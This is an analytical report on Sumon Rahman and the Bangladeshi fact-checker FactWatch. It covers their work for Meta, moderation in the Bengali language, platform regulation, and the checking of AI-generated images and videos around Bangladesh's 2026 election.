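# Sumon Rahman on Platform Accountability, Bengali-Language Moderation and Fact-Checking in Poorer Countries

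## Rahman, FactWatch and its work for Meta, 2017 to 2024

Sumon Rahman is a Bangladeshi media scholar and the founding editor of FactWatch, an organisation in Dhaka that checks online claims, mostly in Bengali, the country's main language. Since 2021 FactWatch has rated posts for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Rahman has also commented in public on how accountable platforms are for what they carry, on checking images and video made with AI, and on what fact-checkers and the public need. His remarks are few and short, but he has first-hand experience of part of Facebook's content moderation, the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, labelling or limiting them.

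Facebook matters more in Bangladesh than in most places. *Misinformation in Bangladesh* (Towhid, 2021), a survey for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, describes rural areas where people know Facebook but have never heard of the internet. False posts there can lead to deaths. In 2019 a rumour spread that the builders of the Padma Bridge needed human sacrifices and that kidnappers were beheading children as offerings. Mobs attacked people they took for the kidnappers, and eight died.

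Rahman came to fact-checking from the humanities, not from computing or a newsroom. His profile at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh (ULAB) lists degrees in philosophy, a doctorate in cultural studies from the University of Queensland and postdoctoral work on health communication at Liverpool. He is dean of social sciences at ULAB and heads its department of media studies and journalism. He has written on popular music among Dhaka's urban poor, on film and on misinformation, and he won a Bangladeshi prize in 2018 for a book of short stories. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper on detecting misinformation on Bangladeshi social media with deep learning. Some English-language reports spell his name Suman Rahman.

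### From a student project to a Facebook partner

FactWatch began on 1 November 2017 as a project of ULAB's journalism department, meant to give students practice in analysing rumours. The American Center in Dhaka, an outreach arm of the US embassy, paid for its first year. Towhid dates the public launch to June 2018. When the grant ended that year, the project continued without outside funding.

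FactWatch had four core staff and two to four student interns each semester when it applied in August 2020 to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which assesses fact-checking organisations against a code of principles. In *Fact Watch*, the assessor, Dinah Fariya, recorded a gap in its output in May 2020 because staff had caught COVID-19. She found it compliant in February 2021, which made it the first IFCN signatory in Bangladesh. In The Daily Star's *ULAB’s FactWatch becomes Bangladesh's first verified signatory of the IFCN*, Rahman welcomed the recognition for "our student-run effort situated in an academic institution".

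The certificate allowed FactWatch to join Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Under the programme, which started in December 2016, Meta pays outside organisations to rate posts so that it can label them and show them to fewer people. The programme began in Bangladesh in April 2020 with one partner, the Indian organisation Boom, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook launches third party fact checking program in Bangladesh* (2020). On 24 May 2021, Facebook added FactWatch and the news agency AFP to review posts in Bengali and English (Baig, *Facebook adds AFP and Fact Watch to fact-checking program in Bangladesh*, 2021).

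Rahman next applied to the IFCN in February 2022, after FactWatch had done this work for nine months. According to the answers in Fariya (2022), in *FactWatch*, the core team had nine members, up from four. FactWatch had published at least 40 fact-checks a month since June 2021, and Meta had given it "financial and knowledge support" since May. The Center for Critical and Qualitative Studies, the ULAB unit that Rahman directs and that runs the project, published a monthly tally of debunked claims for 2021 on its page *FactWatch*. The total was about 365, with monthly figures ranging from 7 in May to 49 in July. Meta's money very likely explains much of the jump, though coronavirus rumours dominated that year and may have added to the workload.

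The subjects FactWatch checked also changed. Towhid had observed that FactWatch, being part of a university, kept mostly to health and socio-religious rumours. The ten sample checks in its first application largely fit that description, with topics including disinfectant tunnels, the dangers of star fruit, and whether hand sanitiser can catch fire. All ten in the 2022 application concern politics. One refuted a rumour that the United States had turned away Bangladesh's state minister for information technology. FactWatch said that both supporters and critics of the government shared that check.

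### From false post to label

Another of those ten samples illustrates the procedure. It dealt with a year-old video of a clash between supporters of the Awami League, then in power, and the rival Bangladesh Nationalist Party.

The first step is to find such a post. Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) sets out the process for every country except the United States, where the company announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme. Meta's software identifies suspect posts from how people respond to them, including whether users flag them as false and whether the comments express disbelief. Meta may show a suspect post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Fact-checkers can also find posts on their own.

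Fact-checkers see Meta's side of the programme as a dashboard with an endless list of viral posts awaiting review, according to *The WEIRD Governance of Fact-Checking and the Politics of Content Moderation* (Vinhas and Bastos, 2023). The paper draws on interviews with 37 fact-checkers in 27 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. The interviews are anonymous, so they are evidence about the programme and not about FactWatch in particular. One Latin American director spoke of a duty to verify 40 items. FactWatch's own monthly figure is also 40, but it is not public whether its contract sets a quota.

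FactWatch then has to choose which claims to check. Its fact-checker Shuvashish Das Ray Dip told Dhaka Tribune for *The battle against misinformation* (2025) that importance comes first, meaning whether a claim could harm a community or the wider public, and how badly. FactWatch also checks claims that have gone viral and that people believe. It doesn't check what politicians say in campaign speeches, though it may check what they say as office-holders. FactWatch's *Additional explanation on 5.1*, a note to the IFCN that sets out this rule, also mentions the legal risk. Under the Digital Security Act then in force, police could arrest journalists for defamation without a warrant.

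Checking a claim is mostly patient searching, and no one at FactWatch does it alone. Dip describes it as building an argument against the claim. The team runs a reverse image search on photographs with Google Lens or a similar tool, and checks videos with a browser plug-in called InVID. If a copy of the clash video went online a year ago, it cannot show a clash from this week. The team also looks at who funds the source and whether it has spread falsehoods before. When an image looks artificial, they try Hive Moderation and Is It AI, which estimate whether AI made or altered a file, but only to get a first idea.

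Fact-checkers then rate the content, choosing among ratings that Meta defines in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024). Meta does not change the ratings they choose.

| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, including real footage passed off as another event | Labels the post and cuts its reach sharply |
| Altered | Images, audio or video that someone has edited or made with AI in a misleading way | Labels the post and cuts its reach sharply |
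| Partly False | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Labels the post and cuts its reach less |
| Missing Context | Posts that imply a false claim without stating it | Labels the post and points to more information |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognise at once | Attaches the fact-check article, with no label |
| True | No inaccurate or misleading information | Attaches the fact-check article, with no label |

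By these definitions the old clash video is False, even if no one edited it. Cases like it are common. In *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions*, Das (2024) of the Tech Global Institute, a policy research group, examined 179 items that six fact-checking organisations had debunked between 15 July and 9 August 2024, during and just after the uprising that brought down the government. Of these, 126 had a False rating and only 10 had an Altered rating, the category that includes AI fakes.

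After a fact-checker rates a post, Meta's software finds identical and nearly identical copies and labels those too. It generally does not label a post that makes the same claim in different words, because a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true. This caution is reasonable, but it lets someone retype a rumour and avoid the label until a fact-checker rates the new version. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered material temporarily lose reach, recommendations and the right to earn money from their posts.

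Fact-checkers cannot take a post down at any point in this procedure. Meta decides what to remove, and Vinhas and Bastos found that the company keeps fact-checkers out of those decisions. Some of their interviewees did not know how the loss of reach works in practice. Meta's rules also exempt politicians from fact-checkers' labels. An African fact-checker described debunking a story that 5G towers spread the coronavirus, then seeing a prominent politician post the same story on Facebook a few weeks later.

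The labels appear only on Meta's own services. In 2024 neither YouTube nor X had a similar programme in Bangladesh, according to Das, although false stories about attacks on Hindus that August appeared on both and on Facebook. FactWatch could publish an article refuting a YouTube video, but it had no comparable way to get the video itself labelled.

Rahman discussed some of these limits in an audio interview with Bytes for All Bangladesh, a volunteer network that works on internet policy. The page introducing the recording, *On online misinformation, disinformation and hate content*, lists how FactWatch deals with hate content on Facebook and "possible policy gaps" among the topics, but does not report what he said about either. It attributes only one opinion to him, that fact-checking is becoming a mainstream practice after being an occasional exercise in some corner of a newspaper. The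 page is undated, but the interview probably took place around March 2022. The page calls FactWatch an official fact-checker for Facebook, so it is later than May 2021, and Bytes for All Bangladesh published a companion article with the same opening sentences on 7 March 2022.

### The 2024 count and why falsehoods spread

FactWatch counted 638 cases of misinformation in 2024, more than 91 of them in August, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *How fact-checking can counter misinformation in Bangladesh* (2025). The monthly average for the year was about 53. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fell from power on 5 August after weeks of student-led protest, and many of that month's falsehoods were invented accounts of violence against minorities. Real attacks were also taking place, and Das cites 205 attacks on minorities across at least 52 districts. Fact-checkers therefore had to separate fabricated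 attacks from real ones, often within hours.

The figure of 638 covers only what FactWatch caught, and a small team catches less than a large one. Rumor Scanner, a Bangladeshi organisation with about 20 people, counted 2,919 false claims in the same year, 2,330 of them on Facebook, as Dhaka Tribune's *Rumor Scanner* (2025) reported. The research group Dismislab, which pools the output of several fact-checkers, found over 3,000 distinct false or misleading items. Its review, covered in The Daily Star's *Misinformation rise by 58pc in 2024*, also shows a surge in August, so the peak does not result from how FactWatch picks its cases. The totals are a much weaker guide to how much false material circulated.

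Rahman attributes the spread to psychology. "Misinformation is crafted to provoke emotional responses," he told the reporters, and people seldom verify a claim, especially when it fits what they already believe. He offered no data for this in the article, but Rumor Scanner's head of operations also names confirmation bias as a cause. The same article describes a journalist, Kamrul Islam, who heard on the night of 5 August that Indian intelligence forces were trapped in Bangladeshi police stations and shooting civilians. He passed the reports to colleagues before checking them, and they posted them on Facebook. By morning he had established that the story was baseless. That a trained reporter did this on a frightening night makes Rahman's account of ordinary users plausible.

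Rahman's explanation is probably incomplete. Vinhas and Bastos cite research suggesting that platforms reward emotional and especially negative political posts. If so, the ranking of posts is part of the cause, along with the people who share them. The article quotes Rahman only on the people. He concludes that teaching the public to evaluate information critically matters as much as fact-checking.

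### Meta's money and Rahman's position

Rahman criticises platforms while leading an organisation that one of them has paid. Facebook also funded a separate project he led in 2021, which trained online news portals to counter misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. When Fariya asked FactWatch in 2022 to say more about its funding, it replied that a non-disclosure agreement with Meta barred it from revealing anything about the contract, and that it therefore published only a rough estimate of how much it receives. The IFCN accepted FactWatch's request for a waiver. Fariya also had FactWatch explain the Facebook work in its public description of its methods.

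The arrangement gives Rahman knowledge that most critics of Facebook lack. His staff rate Bengali posts for Meta, so they can notice which falsehoods return and which copies go unlabelled. But this knowledge covers only fact-checking. Meta decides what to remove, including hate speech, without its fact-checkers, and on that subject Rahman is closer to a well-informed outsider. The non-disclosure agreement also limits what he can reveal about the contract.

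FactWatch stands to gain if Meta spends more on fact-checking in Bangladesh, so any call by Rahman for more spending needs support from people who would not receive the money. But harsh criticism of Meta could put a contract at risk. The fact-checkers who complained to Vinhas and Bastos about Meta's opacity did so anonymously, and most had signed non-disclosure agreements. Rahman criticizes Meta under his own name, which is some reason to think he means what he says, though he could still be wrong.

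## Platform accountability and moderation in Bengali since 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had "just been too politically biased". Indicator, a publication on digital deception, noted a year later that he had offered no evidence for this.

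Under the new system, users who sign up as contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta funds the board to review its moderation decisions.

### The programme outside the United States

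Meta said at the time that it had "no immediate plan" to make the same change abroad, where it had partners in more than 115 countries. Many of these partners prepared for it anyway. In the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*, fact-checkers from six countries discussed what they could lose. Those willing to give figures said Meta supplied roughly 20 to 30 per cent of their budgets. Kemi Busari, who edits the Nigerian organisation Dubawa, said it would have to cut staff if the funding ended suddenly.

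Meta has not suddenly ended the programme outside the United States. A spokesperson told Indicator in January 2026 that it was still running there, and Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. Meta has not announced a withdrawal from Bangladesh, but if its partners there have similar contracts, those contracts expire within weeks. Meta's current payments to these partners are not public, and the non-disclosure agreement that FactWatch described in 2022 would prevent FactWatch from revealing a cut.

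On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes the notes will make the fact-checking programme unnecessary, but gave no timeline. Fact-checkers in those countries keep working during the test, and only contributors can see the notes.

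Bangladesh is not on the list, and by the Oversight Board's criteria it should not be among the next countries either. In March 2026 the board gave Meta non-binding advice to leave out, at least at first, countries with repressive records, large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. Bangladesh has recently had all three. The government cut off the internet during the protests of July 2024. Before the January 2024 election, some 700 Facebook pages posed as news outlets or community groups while running coordinated disinformation campaigns, according to a Tech Global Institute study covered in The Daily Star's *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh*.

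In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) compares the roughly 50,000 notes published in the United States in a year and a half with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. Much of the gap arises because a fact-checker's label carries over to duplicates, whereas contributors have to write and rate a new note for each one. A note also does not affect a post's reach. Mündges coordinates a European network of fact-checkers and therefore has a stake in the programme, but the figures come from Meta.

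Some evidence also suggests that the labels work. A researcher from Sciences Po in Paris spent 18 months inside AFP's French fact-checking unit and recorded 944 false narratives. He and his colleagues compared claims that AFP had checked with similar ones it had not, and found that a fact-check can reduce a claim's reach, Indicator reported. The comparison is imperfect, because AFP skipped some claims for lack of definitive evidence, and such claims may spread differently. The study was also done in France, where AFP had far more resources than a university project in Dhaka.

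### What Rahman argued in November 2025

Rahman called for government regulation of Facebook and YouTube in Dhaka on 2 November 2025, at the launch of a survey by the research group Digitally Right. digibanglatech.news' *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025) reports his argument that misinformation cannot be countered unless the platforms are accountable, so the government must talk to the companies and bring them under regulatory oversight. But he said the interim government, which ran the country between Sheikh Hasina's fall and the election of February 2026, "lacks the leverage to influence these platforms". He blamed the previous administration, saying its misuse of authority had destroyed the state's bargaining power.

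Rahman identified a problem and a general direction for addressing it, but he did not offer a plan. He did not define accountability or name a law that would produce it, and he did not mention Bengali-speaking moderators, classifiers (software trained to sort content into categories such as hate speech) or budgets. Other people have claimed that Meta spends too little on Bengali, and that claim has to be supported by their evidence.

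His description of the government's weakness fits what had happened that summer. On 25 June 2025 Muhammad Yunus, who led the interim government, met Simon Milner, Meta's head of public policy for Asia and the Pacific. Yunus told him that one wrong word could destabilise the country and asked Meta to find an effective way to stop false information. The day before, officials had asked for more Bangladeshi content reviewers and investment in AI models for Bengali, while the police and the telecom regulator, BTRC, wanted faster removals, according to digibanglatech.news' *Interim Chief Urges Meta to Curb Misinformation Undermining Social Harmony* (2025). Milner said Meta was ready to work with the government and had had a dedicated team for Bangladesh for five years, but he is not reported to have promised more reviewers.

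It is harder to tell whether Rahman was right to identify a bad record as the cause. In June 2026, Salahuddin Ahmed, home minister in the government elected that year, gave parliament a different explanation. He said Meta is often slow to answer BTRC's requests and replies that Bangladesh does not have a proper law. According to the newspaper Naya Diganta's account of the session (2026), he concluded that the state cannot apply pressure without legal cover.

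A remark by another minister slightly supports Rahman's view. Faqir Mahbub Anam, who is responsible for telecommunications, told parliament in July that platforms including YouTube and TikTok generally remove material that threatens national security, public order or religious feeling, but are more reluctant when the complaint is that a post defames someone (BSS, *Govt to coordinate with global platforms to remove character-assassination content*, 2026). If the missing law were the only problem, platforms would probably resist both kinds of request. Defamation is also the easiest accusation for politicians to use against critics, so platforms have reason to be wary of such complaints from a state with Bangladesh's history. However, the platforms' own rules prohibit incitement and cover defamation much less, so they might act the same way in a country without that history.

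### Why software struggles with Bengali

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and far fewer such examples exist in Bengali than in English. Bangladeshis may write in Bengali script, spell Bengali words in Latin letters, or switch between Bengali and English within a sentence, a mixture known as "Banglish".

People spell romanised Bengali in different ways. The Daily Star's article on the Tech Global Institute study, for example, spells the word for "homosexual" both *shamakami* and *samakami*. A keyword filter that lists one form will miss the other, along with the word in Bengali script and any deliberate misspelling. The word is neutral in itself and becomes abuse when someone uses it to humiliate a politician, so a filter that lists every variant will also catch news reports and posts by gay rights groups.

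The Tech Global Institute's researchers ran into these difficulties when they analysed nearly 25,000 Facebook posts from the months before the January 2024 election. Their keyword filters were inadequate, so they had experts check and repeatedly revise a growing list of harmful terms. With this method they flagged 1,400 posts as gendered attacks, 70 per cent of which contained sexual insinuations. Women in opposition parties received much of the abuse.

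Those filters were the researchers' own, so their failure shows how hard the task is but does not measure the performance of Meta's classifiers, which do more than match words. The study separately criticises Meta for uneven enforcement and for automated systems that often miss subtle or misspelled slurs. The task has probably become easier since 2024, because large language models handle mixed and misspelled text much better than word lists do. Meta has not disclosed how much it uses these models to moderate Bengali.

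The company has known about the problem since at least 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that became known as the Facebook papers. In one, on India, staff wrote that much anti-Muslim content was never flagged or acted on because the company lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Facebook replied that it had introduced a Bengali classifier for hate speech in 2020 and another for violence and incitement in 2021, so the complaint that Meta has none is out of date. Outsiders still have no figures for how much these classifiers catch or how often they are wrong.

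### The election and Amnesty's questions

On 18 December 2025, mobs attacked the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo, two of Bangladesh's leading newspapers, which showed what can happen when online threats are missed. Social media users had been calling both papers "Indian agents" for months, and some had urged people to burn their offices. Investigations led by The Daily Star and Dismislab found a direct link between the online incitement and the attacks. The Daily Star was investigating an attack on itself, but the threats were public and preceded the violence.

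In *Bangladesh*, a statement from March 2026, Amnesty International cited these attacks when it warned that Meta's delays in moderation could fuel further violence. Amnesty said the Bangladeshi authorities had reportedly complained to Meta about its slow response to posts calling for violence. Amnesty and others had also seen an increase in harmful content, including inflammatory posts about minorities, before the election of 12 February. According to media reports that Amnesty cites, most of the harmful content from abroad came from India.

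These posts come from India, which exposes a gap in the fact-checking programme. Mündges points out that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A Bengali-speaking team in Dhaka may be the first to notice a false story about an attack on a Bangladeshi temple, but if an Indian outlet posted it, the team is discouraged from labelling it.

Amnesty wrote to Meta on 10 February, two days before the vote, to ask how the company was assessing the risks to minorities and what it would do about them. Meta replied that it could not respond within the two weeks allowed. Amnesty has also asked how many people moderate in Bengali, how many reports of content targeting minorities Meta has received, and what it did about them. Amnesty's March statement contains no figures from Meta in reply.

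This evidence makes a reasonable case that Meta responds too slowly in Bangladesh, but a weaker one that a shortage of staff is the reason. Amnesty does not give the length of a typical delay, and missing a two-week deadline for a letter does not show that Meta has too few moderators. Milner's reference to a "dedicated team" is also weak evidence that staffing is adequate, since he is not reported to have given the team's size or said whether its members review posts. Under-resourcing seems likely, but only Meta has the numbers that would prove or disprove it.

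### Censorship and wrongful removals

Governments in Bangladesh could misuse more regulation, a danger Rahman touched on when he accused the previous administration of misusing its authority. Under the Hasina-era Digital Security Act, "negative propaganda" could bring up to 14 years in prison. Chowdhury (2020) reports in *How Critical Voices are Taken Down on Social Media* that police were detaining about three people a day under the act in 2020.

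Critics were losing their Facebook accounts in the same period. Chowdhury, who now runs Digitally Right, identified 40 journalists, bloggers and activists who had reportedly lost access and interviewed 17 of them. About half never got their accounts back. Facebook turned one blogger's profile into a memorial page because someone had sent it "official" proof of his death. The sample is small and the interviewees judged for themselves whether they had done anything wrong, but false death reports are hard to explain as ordinary enforcement.

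Weak automated detection may have made such abuse easier. Facebook acknowledged at the time that its systems lacked the training to detect violations automatically at scale, and that it relied on users' reports to help. When a platform depends on reports, an organised group can silence someone by filing many of them. Poor moderation in Bengali can therefore both leave abuse online and remove legitimate posts.

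False copyright claims have had a similar effect more recently. On 15 February 2026 Meta suspended the main page of the July Revolutionary Alliance, which collects videos of human rights violations during the 2024 uprising and had about 547,000 followers. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* reports that the complaints came from fabricated email accounts. The people named in the complaints told the group, when contacted, that they had filed nothing. The Dissent, a fact-checking outlet, also lost reports to false claims, including checks of AI-generated images.

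The fault in these removals lay in how Meta verifies copyright complaints, so better Bengali classifiers would not have prevented them. The removals are still relevant to what a regulator should demand, because a short legal deadline gives a company a reason to remove first and check later. In Bangladesh, that would probably reward the people who file false complaints.

### Whether disclosure would be safer

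A law could instead require platforms to publish information. Meta might have to report how many Bengali-speaking moderators it employs, how long it takes to act on threats, how many removals it reverses on appeal and what the government has asked it to take down. These reports would not let a minister choose which posts are removed, and they would make the state's requests public, a protection that removal deadlines lack.

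Europe offers a modest precedent for platform reporting. Mündges could count fact-check labels in the European Union because Meta reports them under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, but he knew of no comparable figures for the old programme in the United States. Chowdhury also sought more accountability from Facebook in 2020, when he recommended outside audits of the data that train its AI, more openness about political pressure, and a chance for account holders to respond before Facebook disables their accounts.

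Disclosure would answer only part of the objection. An official could still abuse other powers in the same law, and publishing quarterly figures would not protect a newspaper from a mob outside its office. Amnesty has already asked for much of this information, so a legal duty to disclose it would add something only if it were enforced and Meta had reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it.

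### What the elected government has obtained

The government that took office after the February 2026 election has focused on getting content removed. In June Salahuddin Ahmed told parliament that a neighbouring country had forced Meta to act within 24 hours, and that he wanted deadlines and new penalties in Bangladeshi law. On 30 June parliament passed an amendment providing for the quick removal of harmful, misleading or defamatory AI-made content, according to Dhaka Times (2026). The legal changes were evidently unfinished, because in July Anam still described amendments as work in progress.

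By September journalists and rights groups were objecting that a proposed amendment could put more pressure on online speech and the press. The government replied that the country needs protection from sexual harassment, blackmail and AI fakes, the newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) reports. The information minister conceded that earlier governments had used the Digital Security Act to suppress the press and promised to keep ambiguous words out of the draft, according to a September report in Naya Diganta. The promise matters because Anam's list of offences includes "misleading information" intended to harm the state, a phrase that a future government could interpret very broadly.

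In September Shama Obaid, the state minister for foreign affairs, met Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, in New York and invited the company to open an office in Bangladesh, the news site bdnews24.com (2026) reports. She also raised online harassment with him. The Tech Global Institute had listed her among the women most attacked by Facebook pages before the 2024 election. An office would give the state local staff to summon and a business to penalise, which would help it enforce censorship as much as a disclosure duty.

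Facebook blocked the Awami League's verified page for users in Bangladesh on 3 December 2026, the clearest sign of new leverage. Hasina's party had been using the page, which has more than 4.8 million followers, to publish her speeches. According to a BTRC official quoted in *Facebook restricts Awami League page access in Bangladesh* (2026), the regulator asked for the block because the page was inciting violence and the law bars the party from political activity. The government has asked Meta to restrict several more pages that it accuses of spreading extremism and rumours, according to the broadcaster Ekushey TV (2026).

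The state can now get at least one thing it wants from Meta, which is more than Rahman thought the interim government could do. The block covers everything on the page, although incitement may well have been a sound reason to remove particular posts. Facebook's notice to users names BTRC but does not identify any post that broke the law. There is no public sign that the new government has obtained anything from Meta on Bengali moderators, response times or error rates, or that it has pressed for figures as hard as it has pressed for removals.

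## Verifying AI-made images and video around the February 2026 election

In November 2025, as buses burned in Dhaka, a video spread of an AI-generated security officer accusing the BNP and an Islamist student group of planting bombs to frame the Awami League. The only visible sign that the clip was AI-made was a brief fade-out in the middle, according to The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, which also includes a forecast from Rahman about the coming vote.

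"Voter turnout will decrease, but more importantly, voter choice will be influenced," he said. He thought AI-driven persuasion might shape whom people vote for, often without their realising it, and that campaigns almost always use AI to mislead. He also said that people cannot make informed decisions without tools to verify what they see, and that "those who do have the tools are also struggling". He did not name the tools or give figures.

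The article also warns that people now dismiss inconvenient real footage as AI-made, but there is no sound basis for crediting this warning to Rahman. It appears between Rahman's two quotations but outside the quotation marks, and the sentences just before it reappear at the end of the article, attributed to Qadruddin Shishir, editor of The Dissent.

### Turnout

Turnout on 12 February 2026 was 59.44 per cent. That was around 18 per cent above the January 2024 election, according to Election Commission sources cited in Sylhet Mirror's *59.44% voter turnout in 13th national election* (2026). If Rahman meant that fewer people would vote than in 2024, he was wrong.

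The 2024 election is a poor baseline, though. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) describes the 2026 vote as the first genuinely competitive one since 2008, so people had much more reason to turn out. Rahman may have meant that AI would make turnout lower than it would otherwise have been, which no one can observe directly.

Other factors were also pushing turnout down. The Awami League could not stand in the election, and TikTok networks that favoured it called for a boycott in posts with some 183 million views during the campaign. Since a boycott call can be made without AI, even a fall in turnout would have been weak evidence for Rahman's forecast.

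### How common AI fakes were

AI was used in a small share of false content in most counts, but its use grew as the election approached. In *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines*, written for Dismislab, Raso (2026) found that nine fact-checking organisations identified 4,131 distinct false claims about Bangladesh in 2025, and that 417 of them, or 10 per cent, used AI.

FactWatch debunked 94 false claims between 11 December 2025 and 17 February 2026. Its research coordinator, Zulker Naeen, categorised them in Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026). AI-generated material made up 16 per cent, or about 15 cases. Claims with no source material made up 31 per cent, old or misplaced footage 24 per cent, and fake "photocards" 21 per cent. Bangladeshi media post photocards on Facebook, each with a headline over a picture and the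 outlet's logo, and anyone with basic editing software can imitate them.

A study described in Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) counted 72 AI cases over roughly the same period. This total probably differs from FactWatch's 15 partly because the two counts classify photocards differently. The 72 cases include 20 photocards edited with AI to add false quotes, while FactWatch counts photocards separately.

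Like FactWatch's total for 2024, these counts include only what fact-checkers caught and do not measure how many people saw it. They also cannot be used to test Rahman's remark that AI in elections is almost always deceptive, because the sample would exclude honest uses.

The EU mission identified 173 AI-generated political videos on Facebook and TikTok, with 23 million views according to the main text of its report and 27.8 million according to an annex. More than half promoted Jamaat-e-Islami, the country's largest Islamist party, and a fifth promoted the BNP. Rabbi (2026), in *They look like voters. They're AI*, describes a Dismislab investigation of a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television, which had posted 35 videos of synthetic "voters". One video, which showed a fruit seller criticising the BNP for 28 seconds, had more than 8 million views.

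According to IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026), a study by the non-profit organisation Activate Rights found explicit AI images of female candidates. It also found invented members of minorities urging people to vote for particular parties to avoid danger. The headline describes what the makers were trying to do, but the news agency's account of the study gives no estimate of how many votes they changed.

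### Whether it changed votes

Most of the AI videos promoted Jamaat, and 47 of the 72 AI cases in the Global Voices count targeted the BNP. Jamaat and its main ally also had ten times as many views online as the BNP. But the Jamaat-led alliance lost heavily, winning 77 seats to the BNP-led alliance's 211.

This shows that the side with more AI content does not always win, but the videos may still have had an effect, because Jamaat might have done worse without them. About a fifth of constituencies had margins under five percentage points, and nine had margins under one point, so a small shift could have changed the winner in some seats. The election studies discussed here did not measure such a shift, which would have required surveying the same voters before and after they saw the clips, or comparing similar groups with different exposure.

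Build Up's *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) gives some reason to expect a modest effect. The organisation classified about 499,000 posts from August 2025 to February 2026 and concluded that parties, their media cells and prominent commentators drove most of the hostility online. This hostility corresponded only loosely to how people voted. However, the study analysed posts, so it could not observe whether anyone changed their mind. Direct exposure was also limited, since only about half of voters were active on social media at the end of 2025.

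There is better evidence that people believed the fakes. Comments under several of the Uttorbongo clips suggested that many viewers thought the speakers were real. In another AI video, the daughter of the BNP's leader, Tarique Rahman, appeared to offer 20,000 taka to anyone who left a mobile number, and many people left theirs. Giving away a phone number in the hope of money is a much smaller step than switching parties, but it shows that an AI video can get people to act. Sumon Rahman's warning about unnoticed influence therefore remains plausible, though it is unproven for this election.

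### The photograph of Shadik Kayem

On 12 December 2025 an attacker in Dhaka shot Sharif Osman Hadi, a prospective parliamentary candidate and the spokesperson of a movement that grew out of the 2024 uprising. He later died. Two days after the shooting, a photograph began to circulate that seemed to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's student union, having tea with the suspect, Faisal Karim Masud. Students affiliated with Jamaat had swept that year's campus elections, so the picture could damage the party as well as Kayem.

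FactWatch concluded that AI had generated the entire image. Digi Bangla Tech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025) reported this on 15 December, about a day after the photograph appeared. That is fast for a small team, but the statement gives only a verdict on this picture, without explaining how FactWatch reached it.

FactWatch did explain how it had checked other items in the same batch:

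- A photocard with the logo of the broadcaster RTV blamed the attack on Jamaat's student wing. FactWatch searched RTV's verified pages and found a genuine card with the same picture and a different headline.
- Cards in the name of BBC Bangla used the wrong fonts.
- A portrait that supposedly showed the unmasked suspect on CCTV came up as AI-generated in several detection tools.
- In a six-second clip of the suspect's "arrest" on a train, a hand held him with no person attached to it.

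The tea photograph is harder to check than a forged photocard, which can be compared with RTV's public posts. No one keeps a record of everyone Kayem has met. If AI generated the whole scene, there is no original photograph to find, but a failed search would prove little because a genuine new photograph would have no earlier copy either. Unless other evidence shows that the two men could not have met, fact-checkers have to rely on visual flaws, a watermark or a detection tool.

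FactWatch was probably right. In *Photo showing Juma with Osman Hadi murder suspect is AI‑generated*, Islam reports that Dismislab later found AI had also produced a picture of a different student leader with the same suspect. This makes a campaign of invented meetings more likely, though it is not independent proof about the tea photograph. A published method would let outsiders judge for themselves, which matters when a picture links a named person to a murder.

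Global Voices writes that the photograph would "majorly influence" the election but does not measure that influence. The damage from the fake RTV card that week is better documented. Ruhul Kabir Rizvi, a senior BNP figure, cited the card at a public event and then had to express regret for an "unintentional mistake".

### How the checks work and how they fail

The oldest method is to look closely. In the Uttorbongo videos, Dismislab found skin that was too smooth, wrinkles that changed shape mid-sentence, eyes that did not blink, and lips that did not match the words. Some backgrounds contained lettering that resembled Bengali script but formed no words. A local reader would notice this at once, but a foreign moderator might miss it.

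These clues become less useful as generators improve, and the fake security officer had almost none of them. *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people could not reliably recognise deepfakes but overestimated their ability to do so.

People who look closely at a real picture can also wrongly decide it is fake. Dhaka's police announced that a photograph of one of their officers grabbing a student's face was AI-made, which they said was clear "upon close observation". Md. Touhidul Islam of Dismislab found that it was genuine. Two photographers who had been there confirmed this, as did the file's metadata, which records when and how the camera took the picture.

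FactWatch uses reverse image searches to check photographs, and the same method works for video if the checker searches for still frames from the video. BSS reported that FactWatch did this with a clip of police beating a photojournalist. The search led to a February 2023 news photograph showing the same location and clothing, and FactWatch concluded that someone had used AI to turn the photograph into a video.

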